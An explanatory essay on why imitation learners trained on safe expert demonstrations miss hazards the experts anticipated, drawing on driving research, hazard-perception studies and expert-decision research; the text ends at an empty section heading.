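# What imitation learners miss when experts never show the dangers they avoided

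## What does a demonstration record, and what does it leave out?

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by having it copy recordings of an expert. The expert is often a person driving a car, guiding a robot arm or filling in a web form, but can also be an older control program. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, gives the usual reasons for choosing it: engineers find it hard to write down a numerical reward for good behavior, a machine may exploit a badly written one, and learning by trial and error can be expensive or unsafe. In end-to-end driving, where a learned system turns sensor data into a driving plan, imitation has been more common than trial-and-error training, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Most language agents, programs built on large language models that browse websites or operate software, also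 learn from expert records. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, point out that the supervised fine-tuning used to train these agents is imitation learning.

Safety is hard to learn from demonstrations because people who handle danger well mostly avoid it, so most of their recorded drives are uneventful. Much of what kept those drives uneventful was the driver's thinking, which the recordings don't capture.

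### What goes into the record

An *observation* is what an agent's sensors deliver at one moment, such as camera images and the car's own speed. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as steering, braking or clicking a button. The *state* is the full condition of the world, including whatever the sensors miss, such as a child standing behind a van. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions. A *demonstration* is a recording of an expert's trajectory, but outside a simulator it can hold only observations of the states. A *policy* is a rule, usually a trained network, that maps observations to actions. Many policies output a probability for each possible action instead of a single choice.

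For *Multi-Task Conditional Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation at Crowded Intersections* (2022), researchers collected over 30 hours of human driving at six simulated intersections, using a force-feedback wheel and a pedal. Each training sample combined sensor data, the driver's steering, throttle and brake, and a high-level command. The researchers stored only successful episodes with good control metrics. Selection therefore happened twice, first when the driver avoided trouble and again when the filter removed episodes in which avoidance had failed. Robotics has similar filters. In the survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) mention a system that keeps successful executions for imitation, and they argue for preserving genuine failures as well. They distinguish these failures, such as a dropped cup, which are evidence about the limits of a robot's competence, from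 faulty recordings, such as those caused by a frozen camera.

*Behavior cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats the demonstrations as a list of questions and answers, with the observation as the question and the expert's action as the answer, and it trains the policy to predict the answers. The training procedure minimizes a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

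Here oᵢ is the i-th recorded observation, aᵢ is the action the expert took, θ is the network's adjustable parameters, and π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. A policy that gives that action a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss at that step, while one that gives it 0.1 adds 2.303. Lowering the sum makes the policy behave more like the expert, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, but the loss treats consecutive actions as if they were unrelated. Gao and colleagues replace the single observation with the history of observations and the task, which helps when something important has just gone out of view. With either loss, training covers only the situations the experts visited.

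The formula doesn't include consequences. If the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, the loss is the same whether the remaining 0.1 goes to a harmless action or a fatal one. Policies that output a number, such as a target speed, often train on squared error instead, which also leaves out consequences. If the expert chose 9 m/s, predictions of 5 m/s and 13 m/s get the same penalty because both are off by 4 m/s.

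### The parked van

A driver going 13 m/s (47 km/h) on a residential street approaches a parked van that could be hiding a child. The driver slows to 9 m/s (32 km/h), passes the van, sees nobody and speeds up again. The van is a *latent hazard*, a feature of the scene that could become dangerous but has not.

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the driver reacts plus the distance it covers while braking, or vt + v²/2b for speed v, reaction time t and deceleration b. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², slowing from 13 m/s to 9 m/s cuts the stopping distance from 6.5 + 12.1 = 18.6 m to 4.5 + 5.8 = 10.3 m. If a child appears 12 m ahead, the slower car stops with 1.7 m to spare. The faster car has only 5.5 m left once the driver reacts, and it hits the child at √(13² − 2 × 7 × 5.5), or about 9.6 m/s, which is faster than the careful driver was going before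 braking.

| | Nobody steps out | A child appears 12 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at 9 m/s | Nothing happens; a 30 m stretch takes one second longer | The car stops 1.7 m short |
| Pass at 13 m/s | Nothing happens | The car hits the child at about 9.6 m/s |

The log records only the top left cell. The only sign of the episode is a 4 m/s drop in speed that lasts a few seconds. At ten samples a second, a four-second dip takes up 40 of the 36,000 samples in an hour of driving, and slowing for a speed bump or to look for a house number could produce nearly the same data. A careless driver who held 13 m/s would have produced an equally clean log and finished the trip slightly sooner.

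Something close to the right-hand column happened in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. A nine-year-old got out of a car queuing near a school and crossed the road between that car and the tall SUV in front of it, and a driverless Waymo car struck her. She reported minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), puts the Waymo car's speed at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) in a 25 mph zone. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked to under 6 mph before contact, and the company's model estimates that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

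Waymo's published comparison is between reactions, and it does not include a driver who had already slowed to 10 mph for the queue. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the drop-off hour and the children present (*ODI Resume*, 2026). None of the three documents connects the crash to how Waymo trained its system, so the case illustrates the difference between reacting and anticipating but is not evidence about imitation.

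### Four different gaps

The van log does not identify the cue that prompted the driver to slow. The van may well be in the camera image, but nothing distinguishes it from everything else there. Sometimes the cue is missing altogether, because the driver glimpsed feet under the van or knew that a playground lay behind it. Researchers call this mismatch between what the expert perceives and what the learner receives an "imitation gap". *IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark for studying the gap in driving, restricted what a simulated car could observe and trained it on records of human driving. The car struggled to learn good behavior from the demonstrations alone.

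The problem is worse with experts in simulators, because they can react to road users that no camera could pick up. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) limited such an expert to what the learner's sensors could detect, collected the same amount of data and retrained the same model. The model's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark of long routes, but by barely more than a point on a benchmark of short routes. The expert's performance did not change. The researchers also made the expert more cautious at night and around nearby hazards, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to removing hidden cues. Still, the result suggests that one remedy for a missing cue is to stop the expert from using it. The others are to add a sensor that captures the cue or to record what the driver was attending to.

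Marking the van would still leave out the danger that the driver predicted, because no frame of the log contains a child. More recordings help only slowly. If a child stepped out on one pass in 10,000, a collection of 1,000 passes would contain no such event nine times out of ten. Researchers can collect the careful behavior more easily. Parashar, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations*, re-created a street with a roadside hazard that blocked the view and recorded 24 people driving it in simulation. Recordings like these can show how people handle a blocked view, but not what they expected to come out from behind the obstruction. Someone has to add that information, either by stating it or by staging the event.

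In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) staged this situation by rebuilding street scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and inserting a vehicle with a pedestrian who emerges from behind it. Each scene has a twin with the same vehicle and no pedestrian. Their scripted expert slows before the vehicle in both versions and brakes to a stop only when there is a pedestrian, so the pair covers the whole top row of the table. Before any training on these scenes, two public driving models seldom slowed in advance, scoring 0.100 and 0.297 on a scale where 1 is best. The researchers say they expected low scores because the nuScenes logs contain no such events. The scores don't show whether the human drivers in those logs rarely slowed for parked vehicles, or did slow and the models failed to learn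 it.

A learner can know about a danger without knowing which actions avoid it. From a note on the log reading "a child may be hidden here", it could learn why the driver slowed, but not whether 11 m/s would have been slow enough. (It would not have been, because the car would have hit the child at about 5.5 m/s.) To learn which speeds are safe, it needs the *alternative actions*, meaning everything the expert could have done at that moment but did not, together with their consequences. Zhang and colleagues identify this gap in language agents. An agent that learns to book flights from expert records sees only successful bookings, and never the error message that follows an invalid date.

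The website is an easier case than the van because a wrong date normally triggers the error whenever anyone tries it. Holding 13 m/s past the van almost never causes harm, so a learner that tried it on the recorded street would gather evidence that slowing down wastes a second. The harm occurs only when the learner takes the alternative action and the predicted danger is present, which is the bottom right cell. Filling that cell takes a simulator, a test track with a dummy, or a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what will follow from a proposed action. In each of these, someone also has to arrange for the child to appear.

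Finally, the log contains no recovery from a mistake. If the trained policy reaches the van at 13 m/s, or gets a little too close to the parked cars, the log offers no action to copy because the expert was never in that position. Small errors like these lead a policy into situations unlike those in its training data, a problem known as *distribution shift*. An established remedy is to disturb the expert on purpose. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) added noise to a simulated expert's controls so that the car drifted off course, then removed the drift from the training data and kept the corrections.

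Data of that kind show how to return to the right path but don't fill the other gaps. That expert reacted only to pedestrians already in view, slowing when one was less than 15 m away and stopping when one was within 5 m. By those rules it would have driven past the van at its usual 35 km/h. The record of an expert like this isn't missing any cues or predictions, because the expert never anticipated anything.

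### Considered, or never thought of

Two human drivers can leave identical logs for different reasons. One considers keeping up speed to catch a green light but decides against it because of the van, so passing at 13 m/s is a *rejected option* for that driver. The other slows by habit and never considers passing at 13 m/s. It is still an alternative action, since the car could have done it, but the driver didn't reject it.

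The distinction affects what data can be collected from experts. A driver who considered the faster pass might be able to report it and explain why they decided against it, but a driver who slowed by habit has no such decision to report and may invent an explanation if an interviewer presses for one. How often experts weigh and reject options is a question for psychology. The consequences of passing at 13 m/s depend on the car, the road and the child, so a simulation can work them out whether or not the driver considered passing at that speed.

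Some of the missing information may not matter. A policy that reliably slows for parked vans protects the child as well as the driver it copied did, even if nothing in the network represents a child. The policy may fail when something else hides the child, such as a hedge or a stopped bus, or when the network has learned to respond to something that merely tended to accompany the vans, such as a narrow road. The question is which of the four gaps make a learner less safe, and what can fill them.

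## What do experienced drivers anticipate that novices miss?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied what new drivers fail to predict, because these drivers crash so often. *Situational judgement in driver training and assessment* (Helman, 2008), a review for Britain's driving test authority, notes that crash risk drops sharply in the first six months of driving alone and keeps falling for two or three years. Researchers mostly blame risky attitudes and weak *hazard perception*, the skill of detecting and predicting dangerous situations early enough to act. Poor car control seems to matter less.

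A driving examiner has much the same problem as an imitation learner. Examiners traditionally mark what they see the candidate do. Helman points out that they can't tell whether the candidate missed something or acted deliberately without asking. Hazard tests are meant to get that information using film.

### Timing the response

In the usual hazard perception test, people watch video shot from the driver's seat and press a button as soon as they notice a hazard. Britain has required such a test for a licence since 2002. Each hazard has a scoring window that closes when it is too late to avoid a collision. A press inside the window earns one to five points, with earlier presses earning more, and a press outside it earns none.

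*Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (Crundall, 2016) quotes the official guidance for the British test, which uses a parked vehicle as its example. A candidate who presses on first seeing the vehicle scores nothing, because it is "just a parked vehicle". Candidates can score once its indicator starts to flash. The test therefore rewards people for noticing that a hazard has begun to develop, but gives no credit for pressing because a child might be behind the vehicle.

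Experienced drivers usually respond to hazards sooner. Sun and Hua (2019), in *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, tested 40 drivers in the Chinese city of Dalian who had driven for nine months on average and 35 who had driven for nearly 13 years. The experienced group responded to more of the 24 hazards, and responded faster. They were also 16 years older on average, so it is hard to attribute the difference to driving experience alone.

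Other researchers have found no difference. *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests* (Raftery and Wundersitz, 2026), written for Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, lists three such results among a larger number of positive ones. In one of the three, Sagberg and Bjørnskau (2006) compared 130 novices with only 28 experienced drivers. The results are hard to pool because some researchers count a person with nearly eight years of driving as a novice, while others count a person with one year as experienced.

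A bigger difficulty is that a button press doesn't show what the driver saw, so a press made for the wrong reason can earn full marks. A late press is also ambiguous, because the driver may have missed a pedestrian or may have seen her at once and thought she was no threat.

### Stopping the film

In *What happens next?*, Jackson, Chapman and Crundall (2009) stopped each clip just before the hazard and asked viewers what would happen next, instead of having them press a button. The screen then either went black or kept showing the last frame. When it went black, experienced drivers predicted more hazards than novices. Novices improved when the frame stayed up and they had time to study it.

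The cue was visible in the picture, and novices could often make sense of it given enough time. They seem to lack the habit of looking in the right place beforehand, or the speed to interpret what they find there.

Crundall ran three experiments with the black screen. Viewers answered three questions, worth up to two points each: what the source of the hazard was, where it was and what would happen. Clips with no hazard discouraged guessing. *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers* (Wu, Sun and Gu, 2021) used the same three questions with drivers from four Chinese cities.

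| Experiment | Novices / experienced drivers | Average years of driving | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crundall, clips of different lengths | 15 / 15 | 2.1 / 3.7 | 54% / 78% |
| Crundall, clips cut at different moments | 21 / 21 | 1.8 / 6.4 | 70% / 80% |
| Crundall, visible and hidden hazards | 15 / 15 | 0.9 / 3.4 | 60% / 82% |
| Wu and colleagues | 54 / 47 | 1.1 / 4.6 | 57% / 78% |

The gap in the top row is suspiciously large. Groups of 15 students whose driving experience differed by about a year and a half scored 2.5 standard deviations apart, but the difference in the next experiment was less than one standard deviation. Crundall called for other researchers to repeat the work. The Chinese study supports the basic finding, but its experienced drivers were almost ten years older than its novices. Experience accounted for 45% of the variation in scores before the researchers controlled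 for age, sex and education, and for about 9% of the remaining variation afterwards.

Novices in that study could often say where the hazard was without knowing what would happen next. For locating the hazard, they averaged 1.32 points out of two, against 1.63 for experienced drivers. For predicting what would happen next, they averaged 0.88, against 1.40.

Crundall also tested how early drivers can make a useful prediction. He ended some clips immediately before the hazard and others about 1.25 seconds sooner, when the first clue had just come into view. A car going 13 m/s covers 16 m in that time. Accuracy across both groups fell from 88% to 57% when the clips ended earlier, but experienced drivers kept roughly the same lead over novices. Novices were as confident in their answers as experienced drivers, so they gave little sign of knowing what they had missed.

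### When the danger is out of sight

The third experiment is the closest to the parked van case. In ten of its clips, the future hazard was already visible, such as a pedestrian on the pavement who was about to step out. In another ten, the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian who emerged from behind a parked bus or a car that reversed out of a driveway screened by parked vehicles. Experienced drivers did about equally well on both sets. Novices did much worse when the hazard was hidden, and nearly all of the difference between the groups came from those clips.

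If that result is general, novices are weakest on the cases that a recording conveys worst. Crundall suggests two reasons. A van is less directly linked to a child hidden behind it than a pedestrian on the pavement is to the same pedestrian in the road. Hidden hazards may also be rarer, so new drivers have met fewer of them.

Sun and Hua found a different pattern. Their viewers responded more slowly to hidden hazards, but experience helped slightly more with visible ones. The two tests measure different things, which may explain the conflict. Sun and Hua started timing when a hazard first became detectable, while Crundall stopped the film before the hazard emerged and asked what would happen next. A person can quickly spot a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus without having expected one. Chance could also explain some of the disagreement, since each of Crundall's groups had only 15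 people.

Hidden hazards are also harder for drivers to handle in a simulator. In *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), 35 drivers met vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that were either in plain view or behind an obstruction, and collisions were more likely with the hidden ones. The study did not compare novices with experienced drivers, so its result is about the difficulty of the scenes, not the effect of experience.

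Eye tracking gives some idea of how experienced drivers anticipate hazards. They search more widely from side to side than novices and hold each glance for less time, according to *Self-explaining roads*, a review of visual cognition and road design. In one experiment it describes, all drivers looked at eye-catching objects, but only the experienced ones looked at inconspicuous things that mattered for driving.

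Gaze sometimes doesn't reveal what a driver is predicting. In an earlier simulator study that Crundall discusses, even driving instructors looked fairly late at the objects that concealed hazards. He plausibly suggests that a pedestrian on the pavement needs repeated checking because she could step out at any time, whereas a van matters only once the car is close enough to hit whatever comes out from behind it. Until then, a driver may keep track of the van out of the corner of the eye, which a camera recording eye movements could miss.

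### Unseen, or judged harmless?

Researchers have several ways to separate a driver who missed a hazard from one who saw it and wasn't worried. Eye trackers can divide response time into the time before the driver first looks at the hazard and the time after. Sun and Hua cite studies in which novices looked at hazards about as soon as experienced drivers did, and others in which novices took longer to respond after looking. Those slower novices may have taken longer to understand the danger, since a driver can look at a van without thinking that a child might step out from behind it, or they may have considered the risk low.

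Signal detection analysis measures sensitivity, which is how well people tell dangerous scenes from safe ones, separately from bias, which is how much danger they require before they respond. Sun and Hua describe one such experiment in which untrained novices were slow because of their bias, meaning they needed a scene to look more dangerous before they would call it a hazard.

Sun and Hua measured perceived risk more directly by replaying every clip and asking the drivers to rate its risk from one to five. Experienced drivers gave higher ratings. People who rated the hidden hazards as riskier had also tended to respond to them sooner, but this link was weak. Experience explained about 18% of the variation in response times to hidden hazards, and the ratings explained another 3%. Since the drivers gave their ratings after seeing how each scene turned out, the ratings may not reflect what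 they thought the first time.

In prediction tests, viewers don't have to decide when a scene is dangerous enough to press a button. Their judgement of danger can still affect their scores, because Crundall's viewers could answer that no hazard was coming, and someone who noticed a pedestrian but thought her harmless would then score zero. *Assessing hazard prediction and risk calibration skills* (2025) instead used one set of clips to test e-scooter riders' predictions and another to test how they judged risk.

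Studies disagree about which kind of test works better. Raftery and Wundersitz compare two studies that used the same material for both kinds of test. In the first, with drivers from Britain, Spain and China, experience affected only prediction. In the second, a later British study, experience affected both prediction and response time, with a larger effect on response time. That study also suggested that prediction questions may suit less obvious hazards, which fits Crundall's result with hidden ones.

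The evidence supports both explanations, so I don't expect either to account for every case. Some novices see the hazard but are too relaxed about it, and others do not foresee it. In training, pointing out the van helps only those who overlooked it or did not know what it could hide.

### Do better scores mean fewer crashes?

People who do badly on these tests crash somewhat more often. Raftery and Wundersitz review four large studies of the question, and three found a link.

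Wells and colleagues surveyed new British drivers around 2002, when the hazard test was introduced. Raftery and Wundersitz write that people who had passed the test reported 3% fewer crashes of the relevant kind in their first year than people who had never taken it. Among those who passed, the highest scorers had a crash rate 4.5% lower than the lowest scorers. About half of the drivers answered the first questionnaire, and far fewer answered the later ones.

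Boufous and colleagues had better data, because they linked official test results to police crash records for 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales. Drivers who had failed the hazard test at least twice were 1.83 times as likely to crash in the following year as those who passed the first time. The increase appeared only among men, and a single failure did not predict crashes. Repeated failure may also reflect poor English or a willingness to take risks.

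In Queensland, Horswill and colleagues found that each extra second of response time was associated with 21% more self-reported crashes over the next 12 months. Thomas and colleagues compared young Californian drivers' scores with police-reported crashes and found no correlation.

A weak link is about what one would expect even if anticipation matters a great deal. Crashes are rare, and many have nothing to do with the driver's foresight, such as being hit from behind at a red light. Raftery and Wundersitz add that the better measure would be the number of crashes a driver avoids, but no database contains those. The researchers who want to validate a hazard test are short of the same information as a system learning from safe drives. (Whether training people to score higher prevents crashes is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

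### Why the road is a poor teacher

In 1984 Ray Fuller, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, described driving as *threat avoidance*. A cue, such as the parked van, signals that something unpleasant may follow. The driver can slow down early, or carry on and save a second. Usually nothing happens, and the saved second rewards carrying on. Occasionally the threat is real, and the driver has to brake hard or crashes. The driver's choice depends on the rewards and punishments attached to each option.

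Fuller writes in *Predicting what a driver will do* that safe driving involves learning how cues, behavior and consequences go together. Early action interferes with that learning by removing the consequence. A driver who moves over a lane to stay clear of a lorry never finds out whether the lorry was going to drift. The precaution takes a little effort each time, and the driver gets no evidence that it was worthwhile.

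The parked van is slightly different, because if a child does run out, the careful driver sees the child, stops and learns that slowing was wise. But at the rate of one pass in 10,000 assumed earlier, a driver who passes ten such vans a day would wait nearly three years on average for this to happen once.

Drivers can gradually stop taking precautions under these conditions. Hale and Stoop, in SWOV's *Traffic Safety Theory & Research Methods* (1988), a Dutch conference volume, give the example of a level crossing where the red lights keep flashing after the barrier lifts. The rule is to wait, because a second train may be coming. If drivers hardly ever see a second train, they start to treat the lights as a false alarm. Hale and Stoop offer the crossing as an illustration, without measurements, and call many of their suggestions speculative.

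In the same volume, Groeger and Brown discuss a theory in which people turn repeated actions into automatic routines. They write that the knowledge in such a routine is "not necessarily correct, merely frequent and not contradicted". This applies to both good and bad habits. A driver who always slows for vans and one who never does can both go for years without experience contradicting their habit.

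Someone who only watches is worse off than either the experienced driver or the novice. The driver at least knows what prompted a precaution near a van, and may remember a near miss or an instructor's warning. A watcher who doesn't know what vans can hide can't tell a necessary precaution from a personal quirk.

### How much shows in the controls

Anticipation is partly visible in how people drive. Simulator researchers rely on this when they build routes with latent hazards and treat early slowing as a sign that the driver foresaw trouble. *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness* used six short routes with warning signs visible from about 50 m away. The researchers deliberately chose scenes in which an early change of speed is a particularly good indicator of anticipation, so the link between the two looks stronger than it would on an ordinary drive.

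In *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving*, Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro (2023) could time drivers' anticipation of a hazard because they prompted it with a warning. A message on a simulated phone warned 36 drivers of a hazard, and then a car came toward them on the wrong side of the road. Between the warning and the car's appearance, the drivers' heart rates fell, their pupils widened and they slowed down, although the researchers had expected speed to stay the same at that stage. Anticipating the hazard therefore affected how they drove, at least their speed.

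The trace can also be misleading. In one of Wei and colleagues' scenes, a car signalled and moved into the driver's lane in full view. Fewer than half of the drivers braked noticeably. Those who did had been going 59 km/h on average, and the rest 46 km/h. A test that used braking to measure hazard perception would have marked down the slower drivers, some of whom may have had no need to brake.

The experiments provide good evidence that experienced drivers predict more from the same view of the road, but weaker evidence that those predictions keep them safe. Most of it comes from people watching film rather than driving. The clips also tend to end with a hazard appearing, whereas on the road the useful prediction is usually that a hazard, such as a child, might be there. A small study by Botzer and colleagues, which Raftery and Wundersitz describe, comes closest to linking hazard tests with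 real driving. Among 33 students, those with worse hazard scores braked hard more often over six weeks of ordinary driving. But hard braking can also come from driving fast or from responding well to a real emergency. A more convincing experiment would ask drivers what they expect behind a parked van, then record how the same people drive past one.

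## Do experts consider and reject options, and can they report them?

Experienced drivers foresee dangers that novices miss, but they don't necessarily compare possible responses before acting. Research on fire officers, chess players, surgeons and nurses suggests that experts tend to act without considering a second option, and that they leave out much of what they know when they describe their work. Asking experts which options they rejected, in order to add those options to a demonstration, may therefore often fail.

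### One option at a time

The best-known evidence comes from firefighting. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The officers usually considered just one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two when short of time.

Each interview took about two hours and usually covered a single difficult incident. The officer told the whole story first. The interviewers then went back over it, asking what the officer had seen, known and considered at each point where another action was possible. They counted 156 of these decision points in 32 incidents. At 127 of them, the officer recognized a familiar kind of situation and knew what to do. Officers compared options at 18 and had to invent one at 11. (The discussion in the same report puts the number of comparisons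 at 16.)

The officers usually couldn't name anything else they might have done. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might try and sometimes had to suggest an option themselves. Every decision point therefore had an alternative action, but the officer had rarely considered and rejected it.

The researchers built the *recognition-primed decision model* from these accounts. In this model, the expert first recognizes a familiar type of situation from cues such as the color of the smoke and the layout of the building. This brings to mind what is likely to happen next and the usual responses, starting with the most typical. The expert uses that response unless something about the scene makes it doubtful, in which case the expert first imagines carrying it out there. The expert acts if the imagined outcome is good, and otherwise changes the plan to remove the problem or moves on to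 the next response. The process stops at the first option that seems workable, even if a better one exists.

One officer went through several options this way in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding on to her. The officer first thought of a rescue harness that fastens at the front, but she was face down, and he imagined that turning her over would endanger her and the crew. Fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. Another kind of strap had the same drawbacks, and he couldn't think of a simple enough way to adapt it. He settled on a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It was too big for her, and she slipped out of it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realized only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

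A film of the rescue would have shown the ladder belt, but not the options he rejected or the harm he expected from them, which he described in the interview. The interview also brought up the rope, an alternative he had never considered.

The counts rely on officers' memories of incidents, some more than five years old, so they would miss an option that an officer considered for a second and then forgot. The researchers had to infer many of the answers and did not formally measure whether different coders agreed. They treat the model as a hypothesis. However, the interviewers pressed first for signs of deliberate comparison and looked for other descriptions only when they found none, so their method probably isn't why they found so few comparisons.

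### When experts do compare

Experts seem to compare options more when they have time or don't recognize the situation. One of the fires, at an oil pumping station, took a week to contain and was unlike anything the local officers had seen, so the researchers reported its decision points separately.

| How officers arrived at an action | Pumping station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized a familiar situation | 10 (45%) | 117 (87%) |
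| Compared options | 8 (36%) | 10 (7%) |
| Invented an option | 4 (18%) | 7 (5%) |

Almost all the comparing of options at the pumping station happened in group discussions, so some of the difference may come from people proposing rival ideas rather than from any one officer weighing several.

Chess players have time to think and good reason to look ahead. For *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), de Groot had players think aloud as they chose a move. They searched among alternatives, although even grandmasters seldom examined more than 100 continuations, a tiny share of those available. Top players and amateurs searched about equally widely and deeply. Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the grandmasters' advantage was finding promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones.

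Gary Klein writes in *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a short summary on his website, that the model's most important claim is that experience can make a person's first idea a plausible one. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* by looking at the first moves that players thought of, which were much better than random legal moves. The result supports the claim, but it doesn't show that players consider only their first idea, and de Groot's players clearly considered more.

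None of these studies covers driving. A driver approaching a parked van has a few seconds to act and has probably passed hundreds before, so the situation is more like a routine fire than a chess game. Most drivers who slow down probably do so without considering another speed. A driver deciding whether to overtake on a country road has longer to think, and a person comparing flights on a website can take as long as they like. People demonstrating those tasks are more likely to have considered and rejected other options.

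### What surgeons leave out

Surgeons often teach by talking through an operation as they perform it. Researchers can compare what the surgeons tell trainees with a fuller account of the same operation.

In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The surgeons' department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. A researcher then interviewed them in detail and used their answers to write a checklist of 16 decision points. While teaching, the surgeons had described 43%, 25% and 38% of these points. The checklist included how hard the surgeon could push without causing harm, but the paper does not report who mentioned it.

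Studies of emergency procedures found similar gaps. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, in which the surgeon cuts an opening in the throat so the patient can breathe. On average, they left out 73% of the decision steps and 51% of the actions. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a temporary shunt into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who did this without help omitted nearly 70% of the decision steps.

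The usual explanation is that skills become automatic with practice, so experts carry out parts of a task without being aware of them. Sullivan and colleagues write that experts have "literally lost access" to those decisions. That is probably too strong, because the checklist came from interviews with the same three surgeons, who could still report much of the knowledge when asked the right questions. Some omissions may also have been reasonable. The researchers filmed each surgeon only once, and a surgeon has to choose a tool for removing a polyp only if the patient has one. Whatever the reason, a trainee who heard the narration did not hear about those decisions.

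### Asking about particular cases

The interviews in these studies use *cognitive task analysis*, a family of methods for finding out what experts notice and how they decide. The interviewer usually takes the expert through a procedure or a real incident and asks about the cues, expectations and judgments at each point. This works better than asking for a general description. In the cricothyrotomy study, the experts described 44% of the 46 steps without prompting and 66% with it, which still left out a third.

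Clark and colleagues report a larger benefit. One surgeon's description in a structured interview was about 70% more complete and accurate than the unaided descriptions from nine others. But the comparison depends on that one surgeon, who may have been better at explaining the procedure.

Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the method with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. When the researchers asked about specific babies, the nurses identified a range of cues and patterns. Some were new to the nursing and medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and Gamblian later confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and created a program to teach new nurses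 the early signs.

Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, describes a related danger in more detail, a bowel infection that can kill premature babies. Most of its early signs also appear in babies who don't have it. Militello asked 19 nurses about a case where they had correctly suspected the infection, then about a false alarm and a case they had missed or mistaken for something else. The last two questions are valuable because they cover outcomes that a record of good care would leave out.

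Nursing textbooks often listed the signs without separating early from late ones. The nurses looked for combinations of signs. One or two early gut signs, such as a swelling belly, made them watch more closely. Two or more early gut signs along with signs of infection, such as a change in the baby's color, usually led them to call a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard belly, meant the baby needed help immediately.

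Militello found little difference between how novices and experts assessed the babies, though she had expected one. All five of her less experienced nurses had been nursing for at least two years, which may have been long enough to learn these patterns. The study doesn't test how well the patterns predict the disease. Testing this would require records of babies who showed the same signs and stayed healthy.

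### Reasons that only sound right

Getting an expert to say more doesn't ensure that what they say is true. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the classic case against self-report, Nisbett and Wilson argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. They suggest that people explaining what they did often pick a cause that seems plausible.

In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

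Another experiment gives better evidence about where such explanations come from. Students read an upsetting passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description did not detectably change how strongly the passage affected them, yet 86% of those who had read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the description predicted nearly the same effect, so the readers' reports were no more informative than an outsider's guess.

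Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and they acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out accurate reports. They expect people to report accurately when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A van that might hide a child is both, so a driver who slowed because of it could well say so. But a driver who slowed because the road was narrow might also cite the van, since it sounds like a good reason.

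In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports made under certain conditions. People can report information they are attending to if they speak during the task or very soon afterwards. Their reports are less trustworthy when they have to reconstruct events much later, generalize about their habits or explain why they acted. Nisbett and Wilson often asked people for such explanations, so the two sides disagree less than their reputations suggest.

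The fireground interviews met some of these conditions. The interviewers asked officers to re-create what they had seen, heard and thought at a given moment, and never simply asked why they had acted. But the events were often months old. More recent studies gave experts better reminders. For *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021), nine experts watched video clips of heart bypass operations to help them recall their thinking. For *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues interviewed 102 anesthesiologists who had worked through simulated emergencies.

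The neonatal cues are also harder to dismiss as plausible stories, because a nurse who was guessing would probably have named familiar signs of infection, not signs that are the opposite of those in adults.

### What an interview can't supply

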